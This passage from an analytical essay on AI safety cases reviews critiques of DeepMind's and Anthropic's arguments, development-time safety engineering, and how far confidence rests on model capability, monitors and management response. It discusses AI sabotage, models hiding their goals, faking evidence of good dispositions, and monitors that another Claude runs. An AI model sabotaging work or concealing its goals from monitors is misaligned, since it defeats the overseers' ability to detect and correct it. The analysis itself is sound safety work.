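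Only the CrowdStrike case clearly meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses or about 100 deaths. Both cases were accidents, so neither shows how often deliberate sabotage would get past oversight. But one severe case is enough to refute the claim that ordinary oversight always prevents such harm.

The reviewers also found no description of the assured system's parts and how they fit together. DeepMind's paper did not make clear whether "the AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Search and Android.

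Without such a description, nobody can attribute safety to the design. Suppose the email company announces that its "agent" cannot pay a stranger. If "agent" means the model together with its permission check, the check may be all that prevents the payment, but if it means the model alone, the check plays no part. An engineer who wanted to compare harm with and without the constraint would not know what to switch off, or whether the published tests had included it. Nor could anyone tell which results still applied after the company added a tool.

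### Safety cases written after the fact

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think these problems reflect a wider neglect of established safety engineering. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system goes out of service, recording the hazards they identify and the decisions they make to reduce them. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases are mostly attempts to justify a finished model by showing that it did nothing bad in tests.

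They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also criticise an AI safety case that supports a claim about cyberattacks directly with test evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

The criticism fits DeepMind's argument better than Anthropic's. Claim 1 of Anthropic's February argument is about development. The company says it avoids very long training tasks and tasks that act on the real world, because these might reward power-seeking. It also had Opus 4.5 score its training environments from 0 to 100 for this danger, and none scored above 18. Anthropic told METR that the scan failed on 4 per cent of environments. Staff then did a basic check of those. METR recommended using several different models for such reviews, so that one model's blind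 spot would matter less.

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an engineer can explain why a stronger blade survives a bird strike, but a developer who changes a model's training usually has to test the result to find out whether its disposition improved. Development records are therefore better evidence for architectural constraints than for the model. They could show, for example, who checked that a test environment was sealed, and when.

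### How much rests on each part

For sabotage and scheming, current safety arguments rely mostly on evidence about the model, especially its limited abilities. Anthropic's argument also relies heavily on evidence that the model has good dispositions, but this evidence is convincing only if the model is bad at hiding its goals. Design matters less, and it partly depends on models too, since Anthropic's main internal monitor is another Claude. Of the risks discussed here, only help with known weapons is addressed mainly through design.

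A substantial part of the confidence depends on judgements about neither the design nor the model:

- Anthropic assumes that its eight routes, and others that the same measures would block, cover the vast majority of the risk, although it does not believe that anyone deeply understands the range of possible dangers. As thezvi objects, dangers that a company has already prepared for are a poor sample of those that might surprise it.
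- It assumes that models improve gradually, so that experience with one applies to the next. It would reconsider the February argument if a new model had five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one.
- It expects to respond if it detects even a handful of clear sabotage attempts, by withdrawing the model from important work or watching it more closely. If managers ignored the warnings, a perfect offline monitor would prevent nothing.

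None of these judgements is unreasonable, but better tests of the model or its sandbox would do little to confirm them.

The division of weight will also change as models improve. Opus 4.6 scored 18 per cent on SHADE-Arena, and Anthropic says a score above 60 per cent would clearly be a reason for concern about whether safeguards like its own were still enough. A developer whose model passed that mark could no longer rely on the model's lack of skill. To justify the same rating, the developer would need barriers that hold against a more skilful model, or evidence about the model's goals that such a model could not fake.
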